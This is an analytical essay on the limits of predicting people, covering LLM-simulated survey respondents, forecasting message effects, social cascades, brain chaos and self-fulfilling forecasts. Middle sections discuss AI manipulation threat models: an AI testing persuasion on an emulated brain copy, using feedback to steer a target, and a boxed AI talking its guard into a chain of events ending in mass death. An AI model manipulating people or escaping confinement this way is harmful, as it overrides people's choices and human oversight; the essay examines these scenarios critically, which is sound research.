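One of the surveys had 6,700 simulated respondents. A random sample of that many real people would typically be off by about 0.6 points or less, but the simulated sample was off by 11.4 points when the twins ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and by 13.3 when they ran on GPT-5.1, according to Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026). Simulating more people would not have helped, because the twins tended to be wrong in the same direction. With GPT-5.1, all the twins were dissatisfied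 with the way things were going in the country, compared with 69% of real adults. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 98% of Claude's twins thought China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of real people.

Repeating the previous survey's figure would have predicted President Trump's approval rating better than the twins did. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that real approval was 40% in October 2025, 37% in January 2026 and 34% in April, so repeating the previous figure would have been 3 points off in both January and April. The twins put approval at 46% both times, which was 9 and then 12 points too high. Their estimates were nearly right for Democrats but far too high for Republicans, whose support had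 been falling. Pew used models that were no longer the newest, and it accepts that better ones may have smaller errors.

Errors that all the digital twins share are at least easier to correct than random ones. In *SYN-DIGITS*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) take questions the public has already answered and weight the twins so that their combined answers match the public's. They then use the same weights for a new question. On film ratings and opinion surveys, this cut the gap between simulated and real distributions by 46–57%.

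More detail about simulated people doesn't necessarily bring their answers closer to those of real people. In Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, a language model wrote character sketches from people's film reviews or shopping histories, and other copies of the model answered survey questions in character. On the General Social Survey, about 17% of the simulated answers would have had to change to match each demographic group's real distribution. Telling the model a single fact, such as "You are male", lowered this to 15%. The main problem was that the model often guessed people's demographics wrongly and put their sketches in the wrong group.

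Many surveys already publish national results, so a planner may only need to know how particular groups differ from the national answer. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained a language model on published survey results from about 40 countries to predict these differences. The table shows the share of predicted answers that would have to change to match each group's real answers, so lower is better.

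| Method | New questions in familiar surveys | Newer data, mostly repeated questions |
|---|---|---|
| The national answer for every group | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| Plain statistical model of how each group usually differs | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| The group's last known difference, carried forward | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Imam's language model | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | not in this comparison | 3.7–3.9% |

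These errors are much smaller than Pew's mainly because every method here starts with the correct national answer. Imam's model beats the plain statistical model by 12% on new questions. But on the newer data, it does worse than the rule that each group will differ from the nation as it did last time, and even Claude only slightly beats that rule. Imam founded the company that sells the system. He doesn't disclose his data sources, so nobody else can reproduce the results exactly.

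Other simple baselines have been just as hard to beat. *Population Fidelity* (2026) reports that giving every demographic group the same middle-of-the-survey answer was more accurate than the median language model on every question, although a single answer for all groups cannot show how they differ. In *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), language models did not always beat a program that only measures how similar questions are in meaning.

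### Predicting the effect of a message

An error that is the same for everyone cancels out when a forecaster predicts the difference between two groups. Suppose 40% of people support a policy, and 44% support it after reading an argument in its favour. A model that puts both figures 12 points too high still predicts the argument's 4-point effect correctly. This may be one reason language models have done fairly well at predicting treatment effects, which are differences between two averages.

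Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 American survey experiments in which researchers had shown people different messages at random and compared their answers. The team then repeated each experiment with invented participants:

1. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, a profile of an imaginary American, with details such as age, education and party.
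2. They added one of the messages and asked how that person would answer the survey question.
3. They averaged the answers for each message and subtracted one average from the other.

Across 476 effects, GPT-4's predictions correlated with the real results at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. GPT-4's training data might have included some of the experiments, but the correlation remained high for studies that were not yet public when it was trained.

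The final version of the study appeared in *Nature* in July 2026. As the economist Steve Bickley points out, GPT-4 was good at ranking treatments but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error. If three messages raise support by 2, 4 and 6 points and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is a perfect 1. But R² is −6, which means that predicting the average effect of 4 points for all three messages would be far more accurate. Anyone who knows about the exaggeration can correct for it by halving the predictions. Human forecasters exaggerate too, according to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, and combining their forecasts with GPT-4's was more accurate than using either alone.

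GPT-4 was much less accurate on a second collection of 15 very large studies, which included field experiments, but expert forecasters did no better. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) reran 156 psychology experiments on GPT-4 and two other models. The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects but only 46–63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. They also exaggerated effect sizes.

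Newer models seem to exaggerate effects less. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave several models the published plans of economics studies, without web access, and asked them to forecast results that became public only after the models' training data ended. The most recent model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts about 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a baseline that predicts the average effect in the other papers. The line of best fit for real effects plotted against Astra's forecasts had a slope of 0.86. A slope of 1 would mean no exaggeration, and GPT-4's twofold exaggeration would give a slope of about 0.5. The two studies cover different kinds of experiment, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much of the improvement comes from the models.

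The error of 0.053 is small partly because most of the effects were small, so any cautious guess would have come fairly close. The mean squared error is a stricter test because it gives more weight to large misses. On that measure, Astra scored 0.021, compared with 0.035 for the average of the other papers and 0.040 for predicting no effect. Astra's squared error was therefore about 40% lower than that of the simple average, and some of what remained is noise in the studies themselves. Its forecasts are clearly useful, but they come from only 21 papers, and a few of those account for much of the error.

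These forecasts are about the effects of an intervention, so they are more useful to a would-be manipulator than predictions of what people will do if left alone. Ashokkumar's team tested whether GPT-4 could identify which existing social media posts would most reduce people's willingness to be vaccinated against COVID. Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write such posts could still help someone choose among them.

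### When people copy one another

In most of these survey experiments, people read a message and answered without seeing others' answers. People in a crowd watch one another, so even correct knowledge of every individual may not be enough to predict what the crowd will do.

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, which sets off the second person, then the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still riots, but nobody joins in. The average threshold has risen by only 0.01, yet the riot has shrunk from 100 people to one. A forecaster who misjudged one person's threshold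 by one point would get the size of the riot badly wrong, and a survey of average attitudes would show almost no difference between the two crowds.

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested the idea on a real crowd in 2006, in an experiment known as Music Lab. More than 14,000 people, many of them teenagers, visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The researchers assigned each visitor at random to one of two conditions. People in the independent condition saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were divided among eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads.

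This design made it possible to compare eight runs of the same events, whereas real history happens only once. Different songs won in different worlds, so success did not depend only on the songs and the taste of the audience. The best songs, judged by the independent condition, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. According to Watts, a song called "Lockdown" ranked 26th in the independent condition, first in one world and 40th in another. He also reports that a song in the top five for quality had only about a 50% chance of reaching the top five in a given world.

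Small numbers alone can't explain this. When the researchers split the independent listeners into two random groups, the groups agreed with each other more closely than the worlds did. In a second version of the experiment, the website also sorted the songs by popularity, which made people copy one another more. The gap between hits and flops widened further, and hits became even harder to predict.

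Music Lab was small and artificial, but posts on social media spread in a similar way. Martin and colleagues (2016) tried to forecast how many people would pass on a link posted on Twitter. They had a huge amount of data about the users, the content of the links and how widely earlier posts had spread. Their best model still explained less than half of the variance, and most of what it explained came from the spread of the same user's earlier posts.

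Such a result could mean that the model was poor or that luck played a large part. The team therefore simulated posts spreading through an artificial network in which they knew everything. Very accurate prediction was possible only if all the posts were about equally appealing and the forecaster knew exactly how appealing they were. A slight error about a post's appeal, or slight differences between posts, greatly lowered the limit on accuracy, because each share gives others the chance to share the post, which multiplies the error. The simulation shows that real cascades could be this unpredictable, but whether they are depends on how well the artificial network resembles Twitter.

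The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a broader argument in a paper summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*. He thinks that AI will struggle, as central planners did, to predict outcomes that people produce by influencing one another, because nobody can collect enough data. He concedes that a system that knew "everything about everything" might succeed, and that a powerful AI trained on rich enough data might give an accurate range of probabilities. He is therefore arguing that the obstacle is a lack of data, not that such prediction is impossible in principle. The Twitter study supports him in part, because it suggests that a forecaster would need almost perfect data as well as plenty of it.

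### History and politics

Turchin, whose mathematical study of history is called cliodynamics, accepts that nobody can predict the details of history decades ahead, but he thinks broad waves of unrest can be predicted. Individual actions can change when a peak comes and how high it is, but he expects "a peak in one form or another".

In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, Peter Turchin forecast growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. He pointed to stagnant wages, a growing gap between rich and poor, rising public debt and a surplus of graduates competing for elite jobs. He added that American unrest had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak might be due around 2020. That year brought some of the largest protests in American history, and in January 2021 a mob stormed the Capitol. Turchin and Andrey Korotayev reported in 2020 that riots and anti-government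 demonstrations had increased sharply over the decade in all the countries they examined.

Turchin deserves credit for publishing the forecast in advance, but it is hard to judge how impressive it was. He allowed a margin of a few years on either side of 2020. If major unrest struck at random about once every 50 years, a seven-year window would include an outbreak about 13% of the time. If we also counted lesser unrest that happens about once every 15 years, the chance would be 37%. He didn't specify in the forecast how much unrest would count, so both figures are defensible.

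The fifty-year cycle also rests on only three peaks, and there was no peak around 1820, when the cycle predicts one. Turchin wrote beforehand that a massive unforeseen event might make his forecast fail, but such an event, like the pandemic, can also make a forecast come true. We can't tell from a single run of history how much of the unrest in 2020 would have happened without COVID. Separating skill from luck would take several such forecasts with clear definitions.

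In a tournament that came closer to a fair test, teams of social scientists predicted American trends such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, month by month for up to a year, starting in 2020. The Forecasting Collaborative reported the results in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. All the teams received the historical data. On average, they were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that nothing would change, or than the pooled guesses of members of the public. Teams did better if they knew the subject well and used simple models based on past data. The trends were all averages over large populations, so a large population was not enough to make changes in the average easy for experts to predict.

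AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting individual events, such as whether a ceasefire will hold until a certain date. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, from 2024, averaged the forecasts of 12 language models and found them about as accurate as those of a human crowd. In October 2025, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) were still ahead of the best model in the Forecasting Research Institute's regular comparison, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 (lower is better). Vivalt cites 2026 work from the same institute as evidence that AI has since done better than humans at forecasting geopolitical events. Those humans may not have been superforecasters, and most people are much easier to beat.

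A forecaster can get a very good Brier score without foreseeing which dramatic events will happen. Answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25. Many questions are about whether something dramatic will happen by a deadline, and it usually doesn't, so a forecaster can score well by giving most such events a low probability.

### Separate responses and joint outcomes

How predictable a crowd is depends less on its size than on whether its members influence one another. Some outcomes are averages or totals of separate responses, such as the number of births in a year or the share of people who like a song when they hear it alone. These are easier to predict in a larger crowd, as long as the forecaster isn't wrong about something that affects everyone. Other outcomes arise because people respond to one another, such as which song becomes a hit or whether a protest turns into a revolt.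 In these cases, a larger crowd may only give a small early difference more people to spread through.

One way to tell whether a group outcome is a total of separate decisions or depends on people reacting to one another is to ask whether it would change if nobody could see what anyone else was doing. The same people often produce both kinds of outcome. The day before an election, the result is close to a total of separate decisions, most of them already made, so a good poll can predict it well. Who the candidates will be in eight years is harder to predict, because it depends on thousands of people reacting to one another's ambitions, scandals and endorsements.

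Joint outcomes can still be predictable in their general shape. After watching a few Music Lab worlds, an observer could have predicted that the next would have a few big hits and many flops, but not which songs would be hits. If an AI system sends a message to a million people who each read it alone, it could use a good estimate of the message's average effect to predict the overall result. The same estimate would be much less accurate if those people discussed the message and passed it on.

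## Does chaos in the brain limit what any intelligence could predict?

The predictors described so far often fail because they lack data or use it poorly. A far more intelligent system with far better instruments might overcome both problems. Some researchers argue that even this system couldn't predict people in detail, because tiny physical differences inside a brain can grow until they change what the person does.

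### Laplace's demon and the copied brain

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and can analyse all this information. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" to this intellect, later named Laplace's demon, and that it would see the future as clearly as the past. Heninger and Johnson (2023) quote Laplace in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* because people often assume something similar about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. These people assume that a cleverer system can always predict better, and can therefore do almost anything better.

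A modern version of the demon only needs to know one brain. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from a group that researches the future of AI, describes how an AI might use such knowledge to manipulate someone. In practice, the plan would go roughly like this:

1. The AI measures a person's brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. Researchers call this whole brain emulation.
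2. It says something to the copy and records the response.
3. It resets the copy and tries something else, as many times as it likes.
4. It says to the real person whatever worked best on the copy.

This would solve the problem of the shop with one coupon, because the AI could run its copy of Tom both with and without the coupon.

Nobody can yet predict a person's behaviour by simulating their brain. By 2023 researchers had not even built a simulation that behaves like the worm *C. elegans*, although it has only 302 neurons and they had known how those neurons connect since 1986. Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos would prevent this approach from working for human brains even with the best technology physics allows.

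### Twelve bounces

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, which can happen even if the system follows exact rules with no randomness. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes uncertainty about the state as spreading leftwards through the digits of a number, from the tenths place to the tens.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, gives a simple example. Three round bumpers, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand 5 cm apart on a flat table without friction, and a ball bounces between them. Suppose we know the ball's path only to within a small distance db. Because the bumper is curved, this also makes us unsure of the angle θ at which the ball hits it:

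dθ = db / (R cos θ)

The bounce doubles the uncertainty in the angle. By the time the ball has crossed the gap L to the next bumper, our uncertainty about its path has grown to

2L dθ = 2L db / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db = 5 db

So the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, it reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so we can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next one or miss it. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would let us predict only about four more bounces, because four bounces multiply the uncertainty by at least 5⁴, or 625.

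Heninger says that quantum mechanics forbids placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This limit is too strict for something as heavy as a steel pinball, because the uncertainty principle alone would allow a precision of very roughly 10⁻¹⁷ m. But the extra precision would make only about ten more bounces predictable, so his conclusion barely changes.

For chaotic systems in general, a small error δ₀ grows over a time t to about

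δ₀ × e^(t/T)

where T is the Lyapunov time, in which the error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. (Some researchers use the time in which it doubles.) If we can tolerate an error of Δ, our forecast will last for

t = T × ln(Δ/δ₀)

Since precision appears only inside the logarithm, each extra Lyapunov time of forecast requires measurements 2.7 times as precise.

Some systems are even harder to predict. In a paper discussed in Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that certain fluids have a forecast limit that better measurement can't extend. These fluids have swirls of many sizes, and errors grow faster in the smaller ones. Suppose that halving the initial error adds a day to the forecast, halving it again adds half a day, the next halving adds a quarter of a day, and so on. The total gain never exceeds two days.

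Machine learning can predict simple chaotic systems surprisingly well. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 of them, and the best predicted accurately up to two dozen Lyapunov times ahead. Over 24 Lyapunov times, an error grows by a factor of about 26 billion, so predicting that far ahead requires extraordinarily precise starting data. Data that a computer generates from equations can be that precise, but brain scans are far less precise.

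*How chaotic is chaos?*, a blog post about exaggerated claims of this kind, warns that a model can get the general shape of a system's behaviour right while following the wrong path. It calls claims of accuracy beyond about one Lyapunov time dubious. This is too pessimistic by the formula above, since an error of one part in a million takes about 14 Lyapunov times to reach full size.

### Is the brain chaotic?

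AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), also by Heninger and Johnson, collects evidence of chaos at several scales.

| Scale | Evidence | Time for an error to double |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | Equations based on a squid's nerve fibre can produce steady, regular or chaotic activity, and experiments show similar behaviour | no figure |
| Small networks | Connected neurons from guinea pigs behaved chaotically | 5–10 milliseconds |
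| Sense organs | Retinas responded chaotically to rapidly flashing light | no figure |
| Whole brain | Clearly chaotic during epileptic seizures, but disputed at other times | 0.3–0.5 seconds, during a seizure |

The retina experiment, on salamanders and people, shows how chaos can set in. When a light flashed fewer than nine times a second, the retina responded the same way to every flash. Above nine flashes a second, the response repeated only every two flashes, and above twelve, every four. Above fifteen, it became chaotic, and people said the light seemed to flicker.

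The brain can also turn chaos off. In rabbits, the neurons that process smells normally fire chaotically, but when the rabbit recognises a smell, they settle into a regular rhythm specific to that smell.

The evidence for chaos is weakest at the level of the whole brain. Researchers record the brain's electrical activity with electrodes on the head, each of which picks up signals from millions of neurons. They disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or just noise. Seizures are clearly chaotic but partly predictable, because the rate at which errors grow starts to fall minutes before a seizure begins.

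AI Impacts concludes from the short doubling times that even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching the original brain within about a second. But that time depends on the size of the initial error and how fast it doubles. An error the width of an atom must become about a billion times larger to reach the width of a brain, which takes 30 doublings. This would take 0.15 to 0.3 seconds at the rate measured in guinea pig neurons, and 9 to 15 seconds at the rate measured in seizures. Nobody knows the rate for a healthy human brain, so "about a second" is only a guess, but even 15 seconds would be far too short for anyone planning a week ahead.

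A more serious problem is that two brains can differ in the firing of many neurons and still produce the same behaviour. Both will probably give the same answer when asked for their name. People's survey answers also stay fairly stable over several weeks, which couldn't happen if chaos scrambled everything that determines an answer. Weather is chaotic too, but we can safely predict that Paris will be warmer next July than next January.

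Heninger and Johnson admit that several steps in their argument are uncertain, including whether a normal brain is mostly chaotic and whether uncertainty can grow all the way from atoms to behaviour. If some intermediate level of the brain isn't chaotic, the noise below it averages out, as it does in a computer, where the jostling of atoms in a chip doesn't change whether a bit is 0 or 1. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable, but they don't say which.

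*Chaos in Humans* also gives no example of a molecule in the human brain that amplifies quantum effects. Its examples come from elsewhere in biology, such as photosynthesis and the magnetic sense of birds. It still concludes that completely predicting or controlling a brain's dynamics is impossible. This is plausible if "completely" means in every detail, but a manipulator doesn't need that much detail.

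### Does an imperfect copy still help a persuader?

AI Impacts argues that if nobody can emulate a brain accurately, an AI can't find the best way to influence someone by experimenting on a copy, so superhuman persuasion would be less likely. The group presents this as a starting point for discussion and says it hasn't made the obvious check of how far people can already brainwash one another.

The conclusion is too strong, because an imperfect copy could still be very useful. Suppose an AI wants a donation from Nadia and runs a copy of her a thousand times for each of two appeals, with slightly different random noise in each run. The copy donates in 300 runs after the first appeal and in 600 after the second. Because of chaos, the AI can't be sure what Nadia will do, but it can choose the appeal that is more likely to work. Human persuaders have always had to rely on probabilities too.

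Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are sometimes predictable, but add that the statistics can also change unpredictably or depend on which of several states the system is in. In that case, the 60% might be right for Nadia on the day of the scan and wrong a week later. Experiments would have to show how often this happens to people. The stability of people's habits and survey answers suggests that the odds don't change that fast for much everyday behaviour.

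A persuader may not need a copy of someone's brain. We often predict other people by imagining ourselves in their position. AI Impacts suggests that the rules of thumb we learn this way might predict behaviour better than a detailed brain simulation, just as historical averages predict the weather better than a simulation does after about ten days. Language models don't simulate neurons either, but they can predict the average effect of a message fairly well. We therefore can't infer much from chaos in neurons about how persuasive these models can become, but researchers can test that directly.

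### Acting without foresight

The argument from chaos may also rule out too much, since if unpredictability made intelligence useless, human intelligence would be useless too. Humans can't forecast next month's weather, yet farmers grow crops and airlines keep to timetables. Chaos may well limit what a superintelligence can do, but the pinball calculation doesn't show that this limit is close to human ability.

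Heninger describes how experts at real pinball catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores many points and sends it back to them. They try to keep it away from the bumpers, where its path is chaotic. He takes this as evidence that chaos limits skill, but it also shows that a player can do very well without predicting twelve bounces. An AI could likewise choose plans that don't depend on anything chaotic.

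It could also respond to feedback instead of predicting far ahead. Suppose a pinball player could measure the ball's position to within 0.1 mm after every bounce and nudge it back on course. The error would grow to only about 0.5 mm before the next correction, so she could keep the ball on its path indefinitely. Without those nudges, she would need to place the ball with atomic precision to control it for 12 bounces. Similarly, a manipulator who hears each reply before choosing the next sentence doesn't need to predict the tenth reply in advance.

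AI Impacts says that people might be controllable even if they aren't predictable. Controlling a chaotic system requires correcting errors faster than they grow, using the same kind of influence that causes them. If atomic noise inside the brain affects behaviour, complete control would require adjusting individual atoms there, which no conversation can do. If some level of the brain blocks that noise, the important uncertainty comes from the person's surroundings, which an outsider may be able to influence.

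Even the first case is less reassuring than it sounds, because someone who wants a signature on a contract doesn't need to control every thought that leads to it. People also adjust when something disrupts their plans. A commuter who misses her train will catch the next one, so her arrival at work is easier to predict than her exact journey. This tendency helps a manipulator whose plan fits what the target already wants and hinders one whose plan goes against it.

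To get feedback, the manipulator has to stay in contact with the target. If the target stops replying for a week, prediction errors start to accumulate again.

### Reading choices from brain scans

Some scientists have tried to predict choices by measuring brain activity. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues asked people in a brain scanner to press a button with their left or right index finger whenever they felt like it. According to *Free Will and Neuroscience*, participants also reported when they became aware of their decision. The researchers trained a computer program to recognise which patterns of brain activity came before each choice, then used it to predict choices it hadn't been trained on.

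According to *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, the program was right 55–60% of the time, up to seven seconds before people were aware of deciding. Guessing would be right about half the time. *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* describes a later experiment with a more powerful scanner, in which accuracy reached at most 57%.

These results became famous because they seemed to show that brain activity reveals a choice before the person is aware of making it, but the predictions are weak. If both buttons are equally likely, a program that is right 60% of the time removes only about 3% of the uncertainty, measured in bits. It may not even be detecting a decision, since people's choices follow habits that Hagelbarger's machine could also exploit. In 2012 Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska trained a program only on people's previous responses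 in similar tasks, and it predicted their choices about as well as the brain scans had.

We also can't infer from these experiments how well a better instrument could predict choices. The scanner measures changes in blood flow, which are slow and blur together the activity of huge numbers of neurons. A choice between two buttons with nothing at stake is also unusually arbitrary. People have reasons for most decisions that matter to them, and an observer can often learn those reasons without a scanner.

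### Aaronson's proposal

Chaos amplifies uncertainty that already exists. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) explores the idea that some of this uncertainty could be impossible to remove, even in principle. Scott Aaronson is a computer scientist who works on quantum computing, and he writes here about free will.

Aaronson is looking for what he calls Knightian freedom, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty to which nobody can assign odds. Ordinary quantum randomness doesn't qualify, because physicists can calculate its odds exactly, even though they can't say when a particular radioactive atom will decay. He proposes that the universe may have begun with some quantum states, which he calls freebits, about which nobody could ever have had even probabilistic knowledge. If a freebit reached a brain and chaos amplified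 its effect, it could influence a decision for which no observer could have given reliable odds.

Measuring the brain in advance wouldn't solve the problem, because measuring a quantum state generally disturbs it. Nor could anyone make a perfect copy and experiment on that. The no-cloning theorem shows that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. A machine that copies the state |0⟩ as |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ as |1⟩|1⟩ will, by the rules of quantum mechanics, turn the combination |0⟩ + |1⟩ into

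|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩

These are two linked particles. Two independent copies would be (|0⟩ + |1⟩)(|0⟩ + |1⟩), which is a different state.

Although the theorem is certain, it may not be relevant to people. It doesn't stop anyone from copying the files on a hard disk, because they don't depend on the exact quantum state of the disk's atoms. If memories and habits don't depend on that level of detail either, a rough copy of a brain would preserve them. Aaronson's proposal therefore depends on the same unbroken chain from atoms to behaviour that Heninger and Johnson couldn't establish, and on the existence of freebits, for which there is no evidence yet. Aaronson says he remains sceptical of the proposal himself.

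Even if he is right, a manipulator might not be much worse off, because freebits could make a few finely balanced decisions impossible to forecast while leaving most of a person's behaviour as predictable as it is now.

### Which plans chaos rules out

AI Impacts begins with a story it has heard about superintelligence. An AI locked inside a computer says something to the person guarding it. This slightly changes the guard's tone with the next person he meets, which starts a chain of events that is too complicated for humans to follow and that ends with the AI building factories that can kill everyone. Chaos makes a plan like this hopeless if every link has to happen exactly as the AI foresaw. That would be true even if the brain weren't chaotic, because weather, traffic and chance meetings would disrupt the chain.

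For the same reason, nobody could write one side of a conversation a month ahead and rely on the other person to give the expected replies.

Chaos is less of an obstacle to plans that tolerate surprises. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of working. If the planner can't react to failures, all ten will work only about 35% of the time. If she can notice a failure and retry that step once with the same odds, each step works 99% of the time and the whole plan about 90% of the time, even though her forecasts are no better. Chaos also does little to stop an AI from sending a message to a million people who each read it alone, or from arranging someone's options so that most of the likely choices suit the AI.

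Current systems are far from any limit that chaos might set. The Twin-2K-500 twins missed most of the stable differences between people, and chaos has evidently not erased those differences. A better model could therefore learn much more about people before chaos limited its predictions.

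## What happens when people react to a prediction about them?

If a machine announces that Ines will order tea, she can order coffee. She could do so even if the machine knew the position of every particle in her body and nothing in her brain were chaotic. This looks like a paradox, because if earlier causes determine what Ines does, a perfect predictor should be able to tell her what she will do, yet she can make any announcement wrong.

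The puzzle goes away once we count the announcement as one of the causes of Ines's choice. The machine may know that she will order coffee if it says "tea" and tea if it says "coffee". Its knowledge is then complete, but neither announcement would be true. *Self-Prediction*, an encyclopedia article, points out that this problem isn't specific to humans, because a simple machine could also falsify any prediction it is told. A lamp could do this if it were wired to switch on when it receives the message "off" and off when it receives "on". The article suggests that the predictor should work from a dungeon or a distant planet, where it can't tell its subject anything.

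### Can someone defy a forecast she hasn't heard?

The philosopher Michael Scriven thought that secrecy would not always be enough. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, describes a person who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option she ends up with. He calls her contrapredictive. Suppose she also knows everything the predictor knows about her and has time to work out what follows from it. Then:

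1. Assume that the predictor's information correctly implies that she will choose tea.
2. She has the same information, so she works out that it implies tea.
3. She wants to prove the predictor wrong, so she chooses coffee.
4. The information therefore implied something false, which contradicts the assumption.

So the information must either be wrong or imply nothing about her choice. Reversing the forecast at the last moment doesn't help the predictor, because she can work out the reversal too.

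The philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). They accept that both sides could have perfect data, but object that they may not both be able to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the defier will calculate, and she has to work out what the predictor will calculate. Suppose each calculation takes an hour longer than the one it has to reproduce. If she thinks for 10 hours, the predictor needs 11, but if the predictor thinks for 11, she needs 12. Whichever has more time can win, but they can't both have enough time to finish.

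Scriven's argument still fails if the defier has unlimited time, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then neither would ever finish. Lewis and Richardson concede that for every predictor there is some possible defier it can't predict, but Scriven needed a single defier whom no possible predictor could predict, and he didn't show that one could exist.

Their reply seems right, and it means that whether people can defeat a prediction depends on how their data and computing power compare with the predictor's, rather than on a law of human nature. Most people couldn't defeat a large company's predictions, because they have neither its data about them nor its computers. Predictions from a company that relied on a public language model would be easier to defeat, since a customer with a copy of her own records could use the same model to predict what she will do. The reply doesn't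 help anyone who announces a forecast, because Ines doesn't have to calculate that the forecast is "tea" if she is told it.

### Published forecasts that come true

People's reactions to a forecast can make it less likely to come true (a self-defeating forecast) or more likely (a self-fulfilling one). The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public ones can be self-defeating, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025).

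In 1954 two papers showed that this was too pessimistic. Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, wrote about markets. Let f be the published forecast and R(f) the outcome once people have reacted to it. The forecast comes true if

f = R(f)

Mathematicians call a forecast that is still correct after people react to it a fixed point. Suppose a newspaper forecasts a candidate's share of the vote. If it publishes 0%, the real share can't be lower than the forecast, and if it publishes 100%, the real share can't be higher. So if the real share changes without any jumps as the published forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal somewhere along the way. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to several quantities that affect one another, such as the prices of different goods.

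The theorem doesn't apply to Ines because she has only two options, so her reaction has to jump from one to the other. A crowd can react gradually, with a few more people changing their minds each time the forecast rises a little.

Scriven objected that a crowd's response to a forecast can change abruptly too. Suppose a candidate would win 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but would lose five points if a published forecast put her above 50%. Any forecast of 50% or less is wrong because she gets 52%, and any higher forecast is wrong because she gets 47%. If she would lose only one point, a forecast of 51% would be correct.

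A survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* found that people were more likely to vote for a party after learning that it was gaining in the polls (the bandwagon effect). It found no evidence that losing parties attract sympathy votes (the underdog effect). But Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, treat both effects as real, and link the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to a sense of fairness. Learning that a party is gaining is different from learning that it will win, so the experiment doesn't show whether reactions jump at 50%.

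A correct forecast may be hard to find even when one exists. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know every equation that describes the market, including how far people will believe the forecast, because the correct number is different if they only half believe it. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that in markets with uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

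Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect traffic are hermits, so a forecast of a jam may prevent it. Savers in a bank run are trackers. If they all believe a forecast that the bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, but if they all believe a forecast that it is safe, it survives. Both forecasts are therefore fixed points. Palacio-Vera concludes that when everyone is a tracker, a trusted forecaster can make a correct public forecast even if nobody could have made a correct private one. Such a forecast is correct largely because people act on it.

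### Forecasting again and again

A forecaster who doesn't know how people will react to a forecast could publish one, see what happens, and publish that result as the next forecast. Whether this works depends on how strongly people react.

In an invented example, a website forecasts each week how full a beach car park will be on Saturday. The higher the forecast, the more people stay away, and the percentage of spaces filled is

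outcome = 60 − 0.5 × forecast

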